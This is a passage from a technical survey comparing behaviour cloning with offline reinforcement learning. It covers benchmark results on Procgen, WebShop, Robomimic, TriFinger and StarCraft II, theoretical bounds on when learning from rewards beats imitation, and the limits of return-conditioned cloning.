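| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.12 | 5.03 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.22 | 3.29 | 4.03 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 2.35 | 3.84 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.03 | 1.98 | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 2.21 | 3.04 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
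| Miner | 4.68 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Cloning beat CQL, IQL and BCQ on all seven games, narrowly on CoinRun and by a factor of nine on Miner. A log with random and half-trained play did not help these three methods, although such data should suit methods that use rewards.

The last two columns show a different kind of offline RL. Güzel and colleagues first trained a world model, a network that predicts the next image from the last four images and actions, along with a predictor of rewards and episode endings. They then ran ordinary RL inside this model, so the agent could try actions missing from the log and see the predicted outcomes. The imagined episodes are short and start from logged states, which limits how much prediction errors can build up.

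With random starting states, the world model beat cloning on five of the seven games, mostly by small margins. The larger gains came from choosing the starting states. Half the time, the method reused states from which the agent had recently done better than it expected, assuming that the agent still had something to learn there. This version beat cloning by 17% to 47%. Each run took about four days of training on one graphics card. The method does not explicitly constrain the policy to the logged actions, but the world model is reliable only near the logged data.

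### Shopping from human examples

WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than a million real products. The policy receives an instruction, such as a request for a blue electric foot grinder for less than 50 dollars, and clicks through pages until it buys something. It then receives a reward of up to 10, depending on how well the purchase fits the instruction.

Mediratta and colleagues took 1,571 shopping sessions recorded from people and replayed the clicks on the site to recover the rewards, which worked for 452 sessions. They trained on 398 of these and used the other 54 to choose settings. A training session lasts about nine steps and earns 7.54 on average, so most of the data is fairly good. They tested on 500 instructions.

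Over three runs, cloning scored higher on average than BCQ and CQL on both the training and the test instructions. BCQ bought a perfect match slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions, but cloning did so more often on the test instructions. Mediratta and colleagues did not run IQL because the available actions change from page to page, and they left out the Decision Transformer because the pages are too long for its memory. Cloning, BCQ and CQL all overfitted when trained for longer, which is unsurprising with only 3,700 transitions. WebShop is weaker evidence than Procgen, but it shows that cloning can beat offline RL even when episodes are very short.

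### Human and machine demonstrations for robot arms

Robomimic, the set of robot-arm tasks that Goo and Niekum also used, allows a more direct test of whether it matters who produced the log. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, collected three kinds of data. The first kind is machine-generated and comes from saved versions of an RL agent at different stages of training, much like D4RL's medium-replay logs. A single experienced operator produced the second kind, 200 demonstrations per task by remote control. Six operators of varying skill produced the third kind, giving 50 demonstrations each.

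The tasks range from lifting a cube to hanging a wrench on a frame. The reward depends only on whether the robot completed the task. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. "Cloning with memory" uses a recurrent network that takes earlier observations into account, while the other three methods use only the current one.

| Task and log | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
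|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Transport, one operator | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Can, paired | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

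BCQ beat cloning on the machine-generated logs but lost on almost every human one, tying only on the Lift task, which is easy enough for most methods to reach 100%. CQL did badly nearly everywhere, including on the machine-generated log for the Can task, so its scores probably reflect a poor fit with these tasks as much as the source of the data.

Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people act on more than the current observation. An operator's next move may also depend on earlier moves or on the control device. Adding memory to the cloned policy raised its success on the Transport task from 17% to 71%. But a lack of memory cannot explain why BCQ lost to plain cloning, since neither has memory.

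The rewards may have carried little information. The weaker operators mostly took longer to finish, and a reward for success distinguishes slow demonstrations from quick ones only through the discount factor. The paired log in the last row avoids this problem because it contains a successful and a failed attempt from each starting position, but BCQ still scored 19 points below plain cloning. The best result, 75.3%, came from IRIS, which adds a learned value function to a hierarchical clone. Its lead over cloning with memory is about as large as the variation between runs.

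Mandlekar and colleagues report the best success rate each policy reached at any point in training. Finding that point requires a simulator. Reporting the best rate also inflates results most for methods whose performance fluctuates, so the real advantage of the steadier methods may be larger.

*RoMAN-Flow* (2026), an offline RL method for manipulation, trains on Robomimic's six-operator logs for three of its tasks. Together, these logs contain 900 demonstrations with 174,614 transitions, or about 194 steps per demonstration.

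### A three-fingered robot

Cloning did much worse against offline RL on a physical robot with machine-generated data. The robot, TriFinger, has three arms around a bowl-shaped arena and moves a cube. In the Push task it slides the cube to a target, and in the harder Lift task it picks the cube up, turns it and holds it in a given position. For *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues trained expert policies with PPO in simulation and recorded them on six real robots, for 16 hours per log on Push and 20 hours on Lift. An episode lasts 750 steps on Push and 1,500 on Lift.

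They compared cloning with CQL, IQL, AWAC and critic-regularised regression (CRR), another form of weighted cloning whose weights come from a learned Q-function. The table gives percentage success rates on the real robots over five training runs. "Logged policies" is the success rate of the policies that produced the log.

| Log | Logged policies | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
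| Push, expert | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| Push, half expert and half weak | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 68 | 14 |
| Push, many training stages | 49 | 29 | 30 | 61 | 66 | 2 |
| Lift, expert | 66 | 28 | 54 | 31 | 48 | 0 |
| Lift, half expert and half weak | 40 | 9 | 29 | 12 | 15 | 0 |

CRR, AWAC and IQL beat cloning on every log, including the expert ones, although some of the margins are too small to be meaningful. Rewards can help even with an expert log here, since a third of the logged Lift attempts failed. The reward is also more informative than robomimic's because it rises smoothly at every step as the cube gets closer to the target.

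As a control for the effect of weak data, the benchmark includes a Push log with only the expert half of the half-and-half log. Adding the weak half cut the clone's success from 66% to 48%. AWAC fell from 76% to 69% and IQL from 70% to 68%, while CRR rose from 78% to 84%. These three methods coped reasonably well, and all get their policy by weighted cloning, which can give the weak policy's actions less weight. CQL, which does not use weighted cloning, performed worst.

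*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a later competition that used the same robots and logs. Teams had to learn from each of four logs separately and could test their policies remotely on the robots. The score was the average return over the four logs.

| Entry | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First place | Filtered cloning | 784.5 |
| Logged policies | | 751 |
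| Organisers' baseline | CRR | 714 |
| Second place | TD3+BC with smoother actions | 703 |
| Organisers' baseline | IQL | 655 |
| Shared third place | Supervised learning with a better estimate of the cube's position | 655 |
| Shared third place | IQL | 640 |
| Organisers' baseline | AWAC | 605 |
| Organisers' baseline | Cloning | 516 |
| Organisers' baseline | CQL | 354 |

The organisers were surprised that two of the four winning teams built on cloning. But plain cloning did badly, and the first-place team relied heavily on rewards to choose its data. The team could not separate the expert half of a mixed log with simple rules, because the scores of expert and weak episodes overlapped. So it took a small set of the highest-scoring data, trained a classifier to recognise similar data, added whatever the classifier accepted, and repeated this until the set stopped growing. It also created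 more data by rotating what it had, since the robot's three arms are arranged symmetrically.

The filter worked almost perfectly on the mixed Lift log, where the resulting clone succeeded 46% of the time, against 48% for the same team's clone of the pure expert log. About three quarters of the team's lead over CRR came from this log. On the other three logs, CRR had a slightly higher success rate. The logs also suited filtering, because exactly half of the mixed data came from an expert.

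### StarCraft II: small steps away from a very good clone

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and fight, each seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) used replays of 1.4 million games by human players in the top 22% of the official ranking. Each game gives two episodes, one per player. The researchers removed the moments when a player did nothing, which left about 1,250 steps per episode and 3.5 billion in total. A player has roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and the only reward is the result of the game.

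Mathieu and colleagues trained a clone first and built every other agent on the same network. The clone also receives the ranking of the player whose move it predicts. At test time they set this input to the highest value, so the clone imitates strong players even though it ignores who won. The table gives each agent's rating on the Elo scale used in chess and its win rate against a strong built-in opponent.

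| Agent | Elo | Win rate against built-in bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned AlphaStar agent from 2019, all three factions | 1171 | 75% |
| New clone | 1380 | 88% |
| New clone, fine-tuned on wins by top players | 1485 | 95% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1548 | 98% |
| Offline actor-critic with emphatic weighting | 1563 | 97% |
| Clone with a learned model, plus search while playing | 1578 | 95% |
| Final AlphaStar, with online RL | 2968 | 100% |

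The last three offline agents won 90% to 93% of their games against the cloned AlphaStar agent. Much of this comes from better cloning, because the new clone is 209 Elo points stronger than the old one and should beat it about 77% of the time. By the same Elo calculation, the offline RL agents should beat the new clone 72% to 76% of the time and the fine-tuned clone only 59% to 63%. Learning from rewards therefore does improve the agents, but by less than the 90% suggests. The final AlphaStar agent, which used far more computing power and learned from its own games, is still much stronger.

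#### Which critic they used

The agents that improved on cloning estimated the value of the logged policy. The actor-critic agent first learns $V^\mu(s)$, the expected result when the human players carry on from a state, by predicting the final result of the game. It then starts from the clone and trains the policy with the loss

$$-\sum_t \rho_t\,\big(r_{t+1} + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\big)\,\log\pi(a_t|s_t), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

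where $\hat\mu$ is the clone's estimate of the logged policy. The term in brackets estimates the advantage of the logged action. If the player's chances of winning rose after the move, the loss makes the move more likely, and if they fell, it makes the move less likely. Weighted cloning in AWAC and IQL has a similar form, but its weights are never negative, so it only encourages actions more or less strongly. Mathieu and colleagues applied this loss only to the type of action and its timing, and copied everything else from the clone.

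The critic stays fixed during this step, so the agent is a one-step method in the sense of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. When Mathieu and colleagues replaced $V^\mu$ with the value of the learned policy, updated as the policy changed, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved further from the log. Stopping early would have worked, but they would have had to play games to find the right moment, which their rules did not allow for training.

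Search gave the same result. The third successful agent learns the logged policy, its value and a model that predicts how a game continues, and it searches through possible moves only while it plays. When the agent was also trained on the search results, its policy collapsed onto a few actions with inflated values. Training a new policy on the moves the search chose, then searching again, worked worse than searching once.

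#### What did not work

Offline DQN won no games against the built-in bot. CRR, BCQ and two other methods that learn values for actions won 83% to 84%, about the same as the clone at that setting. So CRR, the best standard method on the TriFinger robots, had no clear advantage over cloning on StarCraft. The study doesn't list results for CQL or IQL. A clone conditioned on winning seemed to ignore the condition.

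Filtering the games helped only for fine-tuning. A clone trained on the full log won 84% of its games against the bot. Training only on games by players rated above 6,000 lowered this to 65%, and training only on those players' wins lowered it to 51%, because too few games remained. Training on the full log and then fine-tuning on about 22,000 wins by top players raised it to 89%.

Mathieu and colleagues give several reasons why the reward is hard to use. The log covers a tiny share of the possible actions, and a win is a poor sign of quality when the players differ so much in skill. A weak player who beats another weak player would still lose to a professional who lost their match. It is easier to learn the value of a position than the value of each of $10^{26}$ possible actions, which fits the success of the agents that learned only state values.

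The researchers trained only one model for most settings because of the cost, and tuned against the built-in bot. Small rating differences may therefore not mean much, but the gap of more than 160 points between the clone and each of the three offline RL agents probably does.

### Clones as a starting point in 2026

Robotics researchers have also started from a clone and improved it with rewards, but they often let the robot gather new experience. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) argue that offline RL suits large logs of mixed quality, while in robotics it is easier to collect a few successful demonstrations. One of their logs, for a kitchen task from D4RL, has only 19 demonstrations.

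Their method, Q2RL, reads a Q-function out of a clone. It assumes that the people who gave the demonstrations chose better actions exponentially more often, so that

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \alpha H(s),$$

where $H(s)$ is the entropy of the clone's choices in the state and $V$ comes from a few trial runs. Take the three-action example from earlier, with logged probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a state value of 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives Q-values of 0.89, 0.19 and −0.90. These are the values that CQL reaches when its penalty outweighs the TD loss completely, so they rank the actions only by how common they are.

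The rewards are used afterwards. At each step the robot compares the value of the clone's action, given by this fixed Q-function, with the value of an action from a second policy that is learning online, and takes the action with the higher value. The online policy also keeps a cloning term in its loss, which makes its movements safer and smoother. On most simulated tasks the method raised success from 50–60% for the clone to 80–100%, and on real robots it took one to two hours of practice. Because the method improves the clones through online practice, these results do not show whether offline RL could have improved them without it.

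Purely offline methods have also kept cloning. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses a generative model, of the kind used for images, as its policy, but trains it on the sum of a Q-value term and a cloning term, as TD3+BC does.

### The pattern across benchmarks

| Benchmark | Who produced the log | Environments | Steps per episode | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | People | New instruction each time | About 9 | Cloning ahead |
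| Robomimic, human logs | People | One per task | About 190 | Cloning ahead |
| Robomimic, machine logs | RL agent at many stages | One per task | Not stated | BCQ ahead, CQL level or behind |
| TriFinger | Trained policies, some weak | One per task | 750 or 1,500 | Weighted cloning ahead of plain cloning, CQL behind |
| Procgen, one level, mixed log | PPO at two stages | One | Varies | Offline RL level or ahead |
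| Procgen, 200 levels | PPO at one or two stages | New levels in the test | Varies | Cloning ahead |
| StarCraft II | Millions of human games | 10 maps, changing opponents | About 1,250 | One-step methods ahead, others level or behind |
| NetHack | One bot | New dungeon each game | About 28,000 | Cloning ahead or level |

Neither method did consistently better as episodes got longer. Cloning did best on the shortest episodes, nine-step shopping sessions, and on the longest, 28,000-step NetHack games, while offline RL won at lengths in between. Length may still matter within a benchmark, but none of these studies varied it while holding everything else fixed.

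The source of the data fits the results better. Offline RL beat cloning mainly on logs from machines at different levels of skill, which contain good and bad actions in similar situations. It lost on human logs, except on StarCraft II, where the log was thousands of times larger than the others and the successful methods changed the cloned policy only slightly. Human logs also tend to have sparse rewards, as in robomimic and StarCraft, so the effects of human data and sparse rewards are hard to separate. The paired log in robomimic comes closest to a test, and BCQ lost to cloning there even though the rewards clearly marked the bad attempts.

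The number of environments is the clearest factor, because Mediratta and colleagues varied it while keeping the methods and kinds of log the same. Offline RL was competitive with cloning on one level but did worse on 200. The results on NetHack and on the seven Procgen games of Güzel and colleagues fit this pattern. StarCraft II again does not quite fit, since its opponents and maps vary from game to game.

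The choice of method matters as much as the kind of log. CQL lost to cloning in nearly every comparison that used a robot or more than one game level, and it failed completely in several of them. Outside Procgen's single levels, most of the wins over plain cloning came from CRR, AWAC, IQL and the StarCraft actor-critic agents, which train their policies on reweighted logged actions.

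## When learning from rewards should beat imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, derive guarantees on how much return each approach can lose compared with the best possible policy in an environment with a finite number of states. These guarantees explain part of the pattern across the benchmarks above.

### How well the log covers the best policy

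Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the optimal policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps discounted, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log's transitions with that state and action. The coverage coefficient $C^*$ is the smallest number for which

$$d^*(s,a) \le C^*\,\mu(s,a)$$

holds for every state and action. If the optimal policy produced the log, $C^* = 1$. If the logged policy visits the same states but takes a wrong action 2% of the time, $C^*$ is $1/0.98$, or about 1.02. A log that is half expert data and half junk has a $C^*$ of at most 2, however bad the junk is. If the log lacks an action that the optimal policy needs, $C^*$ is infinite.

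Kumar and colleagues also assume that no trajectory can earn more than 1, which fits tasks that end in success or failure. Their clone copies the logged action frequencies and acts at random in states that the log does not contain. Their RL method estimates rewards and transitions by counting, subtracts a penalty from the reward of each action, and plans with the result. The penalty is larger for actions that appear rarely. With $|S|$ states, $N$ logged transitions and an effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the expected loss of return is at most

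$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{pessimistic RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

The first cloning term comes from mistakes in the log. A policy that errs on 2% of its steps makes about 0.4 mistakes in 20 steps, and each one can lose the whole return. The term is 0.2 in this case, the same order of magnitude as 0.4. It does not depend on $N$, so more data of the same quality does not reduce it.

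The second cloning term comes from states missing from the log. A state that makes up a share $p$ of the data is missing with probability $(1-p)^N$. The product $p(1-p)^N$ measures how much such a state can hurt performance, and it is never more than $4/(9N)$. It is largest when $p$ is about $1/N$, because the state is then common enough for the policy to meet but still has about a 37% chance of being missing. Summing over $|S|$ states and $H$ steps gives a term of order $|S|H/N$.

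The RL bound works differently because pessimism protects against rare actions. If a bad action looks good after one lucky try, its penalty is large and the planner avoids it. The loss is then at most about twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's own route. An action on that route appears about $N\mu(s,a)$ times in the log, which is at least $N d^*(s,a)/C^*$. One part of the penalty shrinks as one over this count, and it contributes

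$$H\sum_s d^*(s,\pi^*(s))\cdot\frac{C^*}{N\,d^*(s,\pi^*(s))} = \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}.$$

The other parts shrink as one over the square root of the count, like the error of an average, and give the square-root term. If $C^*$ is finite, both terms go to zero as the log grows.

With 50 states and a horizon of 20, the bounds are as follows.

| Transitions in the log | $C^*$ | Cloning | Pessimistic RL |
|---|---|---|---|
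| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 1.02 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 10 million | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

These bounds are worst-case guarantees, not measured scores. Real policies can do much better than their bounds, and the omitted constants could move where the two bounds cross. How the bounds change with log size is more informative than the individual numbers. On perfect data, the clone only has to copy the expert's action, while the RL method has to estimate values from noisy averages. Once the log contains mistakes, the clone's bound stops improving as the log grows.

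Setting the cloning mistakes equal to the RL method's square-root term gives the crossing point,

$$C^* - 1 \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{HN}}.$$

This is 0.01 for the small log and 0.001 for the large one. So RL needs less room for improvement when the log is large or the horizon is long, and more when there are many states.

### No method can always beat cloning on expert data

Kumar and colleagues also prove that for any offline method there is an environment, with a deterministic expert and returns capped at 1, in which the method loses on the order of $|S|H/N$ even when the expert produced the whole log. The loss arises because the log has no information about the right action in states it doesn't contain, so any method has to guess there. Cloning matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

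Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) caution in *Rethinking ValueDice* that a worst-case result of this kind does not make cloning the best method on every task. In the hard examples, one wrong action leads to a state with zero reward forever, and a task where mistakes are reversible leaves more room to improve on cloning. They also used the result to examine ValueDice, an imitation method that had outperformed cloning on simulated walking robots from a single expert trajectory. They showed that ValueDice could reduce to cloning without new interaction, and that a clone with weight decay, a standard guard against overfitting, also nearly matched the expert. A method that clearly beats cloning may therefore have been compared with a poorly regularised clone.

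### Long episodes matter less than they seem

For cloning from perfect data, the term $|S|H/N$ does not grow with the episode length $H$ if the number of episodes is fixed. $N$ counts transitions, so a log of $n$ episodes with $H$ steps each has $N = nH$, and the term equals $|S|/n$.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a similar result without counting states. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the expert, and let no trajectory earn more than $R$. If the expert is deterministic and the clone minimises the logarithmic loss on $n$ expert episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most

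$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies, $\delta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and 5,000 episodes, this is 0.028 whether an episode lasts 20 steps or 28,000. The classical analysis has an additional factor of $H$.

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose the expert acts, and at each step the clone also chooses an action that is not carried out. The probability that any given episode occurs without a disagreement is the product of the environment's transition probabilities, the expert's action probabilities and the clone's. This product is the same whichever policy acts, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same in the clone's episodes as in the expert's. Each episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$ in reward, and the logarithmic loss keeps the chance of such an episode small, on the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$.

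The guarantee requires the same network to act at every step. If the policy had separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$, and the bound would depend on the horizon again. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon, which is still better than the classical quadratic growth. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall, measured on a scale that did not depend on the horizon, stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer.

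Experts that randomize their actions are harder to copy, and the worst-case bound falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. A more precise bound depends on how much the expert's actions vary in value, so random choices between equally good actions do not worsen it. A log from several people of different skill would be a difficult case.

These results compare the clone with the logged policy, while $C^*$ compares the logged policy with the optimal one. They remove most of the argument that cloning good data must fail in long episodes, but they do not affect the term $(C^*-1)H/2$, which comes from faithfully copying a flawed policy. A long horizon is therefore a reason to use rewards mainly when the logged policy could be improved.

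### Conditions that favour rewards

Kumar and colleagues identify several situations in which offline RL should outperform imitation even if the logged data is near-expert. One is a change in the starting states. If a robot starts its task in positions that were rare in the demonstrations, $C^*$ is greater than 1 even though the demonstrator always acted perfectly.

Offline RL should also beat imitation when rewards are sparse. If the only reward in a trajectory is 1 for success, the RL bound grows with the square root of the horizon $H$. This bound is also tighter by a factor of $H^2$ than an earlier one for a similar pessimistic method, partly because the total reward is capped at 1.

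A third situation is a task with few critical states. A state is non-critical if many actions are nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse. For example, a robot can move its hand towards an object by many routes, but it must close its fingers in the right place. A path along a cliff is the opposite extreme, with critical states throughout, because every wrong step is fatal.

In non-critical states, rewards make it easy to identify a good action, and any good action will do. For an RL method that avoids rare actions, the chance of choosing a bad action in these states falls exponentially with the number of samples $N$. A clone copies the expert's occasional bad choices, so its chance of error falls only in proportion to $1/N$. If a typical episode has about one critical step, the RL method has the better guarantee.

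The assumptions behind this proof are hard to satisfy together. It requires a $C^*$ of at most $1 + 1/N$, so on average the whole log contains fewer than one transition with an action that the optimal policy never takes. It also requires every action, including the bad ones, to appear many times in every state. The proof explains how rewards could help, but a real log is unlikely to meet both conditions.

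Noisy data may help RL too. A log of perfect trips covers only the correct path, while a log with slips and failures also records what happens off it. An RL method can use the failures to learn which actions to avoid, whereas a clone would imitate them. The formal condition is that every state and action that takes up at least a share $b/H$ of the optimal policy's time must make up at least a share $b$ of the log.

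From this condition, Kumar and colleagues conclude that offline RL on noisy data loses on the order of $\sqrt{H}$, compared with $H$ for a clone of expert data. They derive this rate by setting $b = \sqrt{H}/N$, which makes the bound at least $\sqrt{H}$. For a horizon of 20 that is about 4.5, but no policy can lose more than 1. The bound becomes informative only for larger $b$, when the log covers the important states much more thoroughly. The case for noisy data therefore rests mostly on experiments.

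### The experiments and how they were tuned

Kumar and colleagues first tested their predictions on small grids with 100 cells, where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava and moves in the wrong direction 10% of the time. Cloning did best when the optimal policy produced the log and the starting states matched. Offline RL did much better than cloning when the starting states differed, and its advantage grew as they replaced more of the log with random behaviour.

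For larger tasks they used CQL and tuned it without any trial runs in the simulator, by watching the average Q-value during training. If it rose and then kept falling, they took this as a sign of overfitting, added dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), and kept the first checkpoint after the peak. If it rose and levelled off, they took this as a sign of underfitting and added a regulariser that lets the network use more of its capacity. On AntMaze and the robotic-hand tasks they also tried seven penalty weights from 0.01 to 20 and chose the smallest for which the Q-values did not diverge. For cloning they reported the best checkpoint of each run, which requires testing in the simulator and so favours cloning.

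The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. In the drawer tasks, a robot arm must use camera images to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. Each drawer log contains 5,000 episodes. The noisy logs come from a less precise version of the script that produced the expert logs.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | CQL untuned, expert log | CQL tuned, expert log | CQL, noisy log |
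|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close one drawer, open another | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Remove an obstacle, open drawer | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| AntMaze medium, fixed start | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | |
| AntMaze medium, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | |
| AntMaze large, fixed start | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| Hand, hammer | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | |
| Hand, door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | |
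| Hand, pen | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | |

With expert data, tuned CQL clearly beat cloning only on the drawer tasks. Most of the other gaps were about as large as the variation between runs. Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on eight of the nine tasks, so insufficient tuning may also explain some of CQL's poor results in other benchmarks, though not those on Procgen.

The noisy logs raised CQL's success on the drawer tasks by 40 to 62 points. The comparison with cloning mixes the effect of the algorithm with that of the data, because the clone learned from expert data and CQL from noisy data. Cloning only the successful episodes in the noisy log would have been a useful control, since there are many of them.

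Tuned CQL beat cloning on five of seven Atari games, losing on Pong and Q\*bert, when both learned from a million transitions per game from the end of another agent's training. Kumar and colleagues then replaced half of the log with data from the start of that agent's training and compared CQL with one-step RL. CQL won on the same five games, scoring 125 against 23 on Seaquest, for example. This agrees with their proof that several rounds of improvement beat one when the logged policy is poor and many improvements remain. However, the one-step method had to use a single temperature for all games, and its results varied greatly with that setting.

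### Two paths that cross

The clearest advantage of learning values is stitching. Suppose a log contains 100 episodes on a small graph. In 45 of them, the agent goes from A through a crossing M to a dead end D. In another 45, it goes from A to a different dead end, X. In the remaining 10, it starts at B and goes through M to the goal G, which gives the only reward, 1. The best route from A is A–M–G, but no episode contains it.

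Q-learning that uses only logged actions finds this route. It assigns a value of 1 to moving from M to G. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from A to M is then worth 0.9 and moving from A to X is worth 0. The two halves of the route can come from different episodes because the update at A uses the value learned at M.

A clone moves from A to M half the time. At M it copies all 55 logged visits, of which 10 went to G, so it reaches the goal in only 9% of its episodes.

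Filtered cloning with the best tenth of the log keeps only the 10 episodes from B. It learns to go from M to G but has no data for A. If it picks one of the two actions there at random, it reaches the goal half the time. Filtering recovers the best complete runs in a log, along with anything that can be learned from their final stretches, but it can't connect a poor run to a good one.

Filtering can still help when the log contains complete good runs. In the earlier example with 50 states and 100,000 transitions, cloning a log with $C^* = 1.02$ has a bound of 0.21. If keeping only the best tenth of the data lowers $C^*$ to 1, the first term of the bound disappears and the second becomes ten times larger, giving a bound of 0.10. This is close to the 0.11 for pessimistic RL on the full log.

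### Asking a clone for a high return

Return-conditioned cloning uses the rewards without discarding any data. It trains a policy $\pi(a|s,g)$ to predict the logged action from the state and the return $g$ collected over the rest of the episode. At test time, the user sets $g$ to a high value. *RvS* (2021) groups this method with goal-conditioned cloning, where the policy receives a target state instead of a return. The Decision Transformer from the Procgen comparison is a return-conditioned policy with memory.

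Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a policy learns from unlimited data. By Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \mu(a|s)\,\frac{P_\mu(g|s,a)}{P_\mu(g|s)},$$

where $\mu(a|s)$ is the logged policy and $P_\mu$ gives the probabilities of returns under it. So this is also a form of weighted cloning, but the weight depends on how often an action led to exactly the return $g$ and not on its average value.

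On the graph, every logged episode from A earned 0. Setting the target return to 1 at A makes the denominator zero, so a neural network can only extrapolate. Setting it to 0 sends the policy to M half the time. The usual rule then subtracts the rewards received so far from the target, which leaves it at 0. Every logged episode that passed through M and earned 0 went to D, so the policy goes there too and never reaches the goal. Someone who knew to set the target to 0 at A and 1 at M would reach the goal half the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove for a similar graph that no choice of targets succeeds more often.

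Memory makes the problem worse, because every agent in the log that came to M from A went on to D, and a policy with memory of its route does the same.

| Method | Episodes from A that reach the goal |
|---|---|
| Cloning | 9% |
| Filtered cloning, best tenth | 50%, by guessing at A |
| Return-conditioned cloning, target 0 | 0% |
| Return-conditioned cloning, target 0 at A and 1 at M | 50% |
| Q-learning over logged actions | 100% |

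The failure also occurs with neural networks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained policies to steer a point around a wall to a goal, using logs that contained the two halves of the route in separate trajectories. In the easier log, all trajectories from the starting area moved in the useful direction. A return-conditioned policy without memory did almost as well there as the methods that learn values, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. The harder log added trajectories that left the start in a wrong direction. The policy without memory then did no better than filtered cloning, which suggests that it had succeeded on the easier log by following the majority. TD3+BC also did poorly on the harder log, so a method with a value function can still fail at stitching if its cloning term pulls it towards common but useless actions.

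Chance causes a separate problem. Suppose one action wins a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but the logged policy chooses it only 10% of the time. The other action wins with probability 0.1, and the logged policy chooses it 90% of the time. The two actions appear equally often among the winning episodes, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its episodes, although always choosing the better action would win 90%. Cloning only the winning episodes has the same bias. With enough data, estimating each action's average reward would identify the better one.

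Even in deterministic environments, high returns may be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a four-state example in which any target return that improves on the logged policy appears in at most one of $10^{H/2}$ episodes. With $H = 20$, that is one in ten billion. A method that learns values needs only enough examples of each transition. If returns are deterministic and the desired return appears often enough in the log, return-conditioned cloning recovers the optimal policy, and its training is simpler and more stable.

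How a policy responds to a requested return higher than any in the log depends on its architecture. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simple network trained on mostly poor walking data did much worse when given such a request. The Decision Transformer remained stable, apparently because it can ignore the requested return. Filtering out weak trajectories would discard most of such a log, so they gave better trajectories more weight instead. They also trained the policy to stay close to logged actions when the requested return is very high. Together, these changes raised scores on D4RL's walking robots by 18% for the simple network and 8% for the Decision Transformer. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) continued the work on stronger guarantees.

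### Which conditions the benchmarks meet

The hard benchmarks meet some of these conditions but rarely all. The entries below are rough judgements, because computing $C^*$ requires knowing the optimal policy.

| Log | Room above the logged policy | Return capped by success or failure | Several actions logged in similar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Large, needs stitching | Yes | Yes |
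| StarCraft II | Large | Yes | Yes for common choices, no for most of the $10^{26}$ actions |
| Robomimic, human | Moderate, mostly speed | Yes | Some, but few demonstrations |
| Procgen, expert log, 200 levels | Small on the logged levels | Depends on the game | Few |
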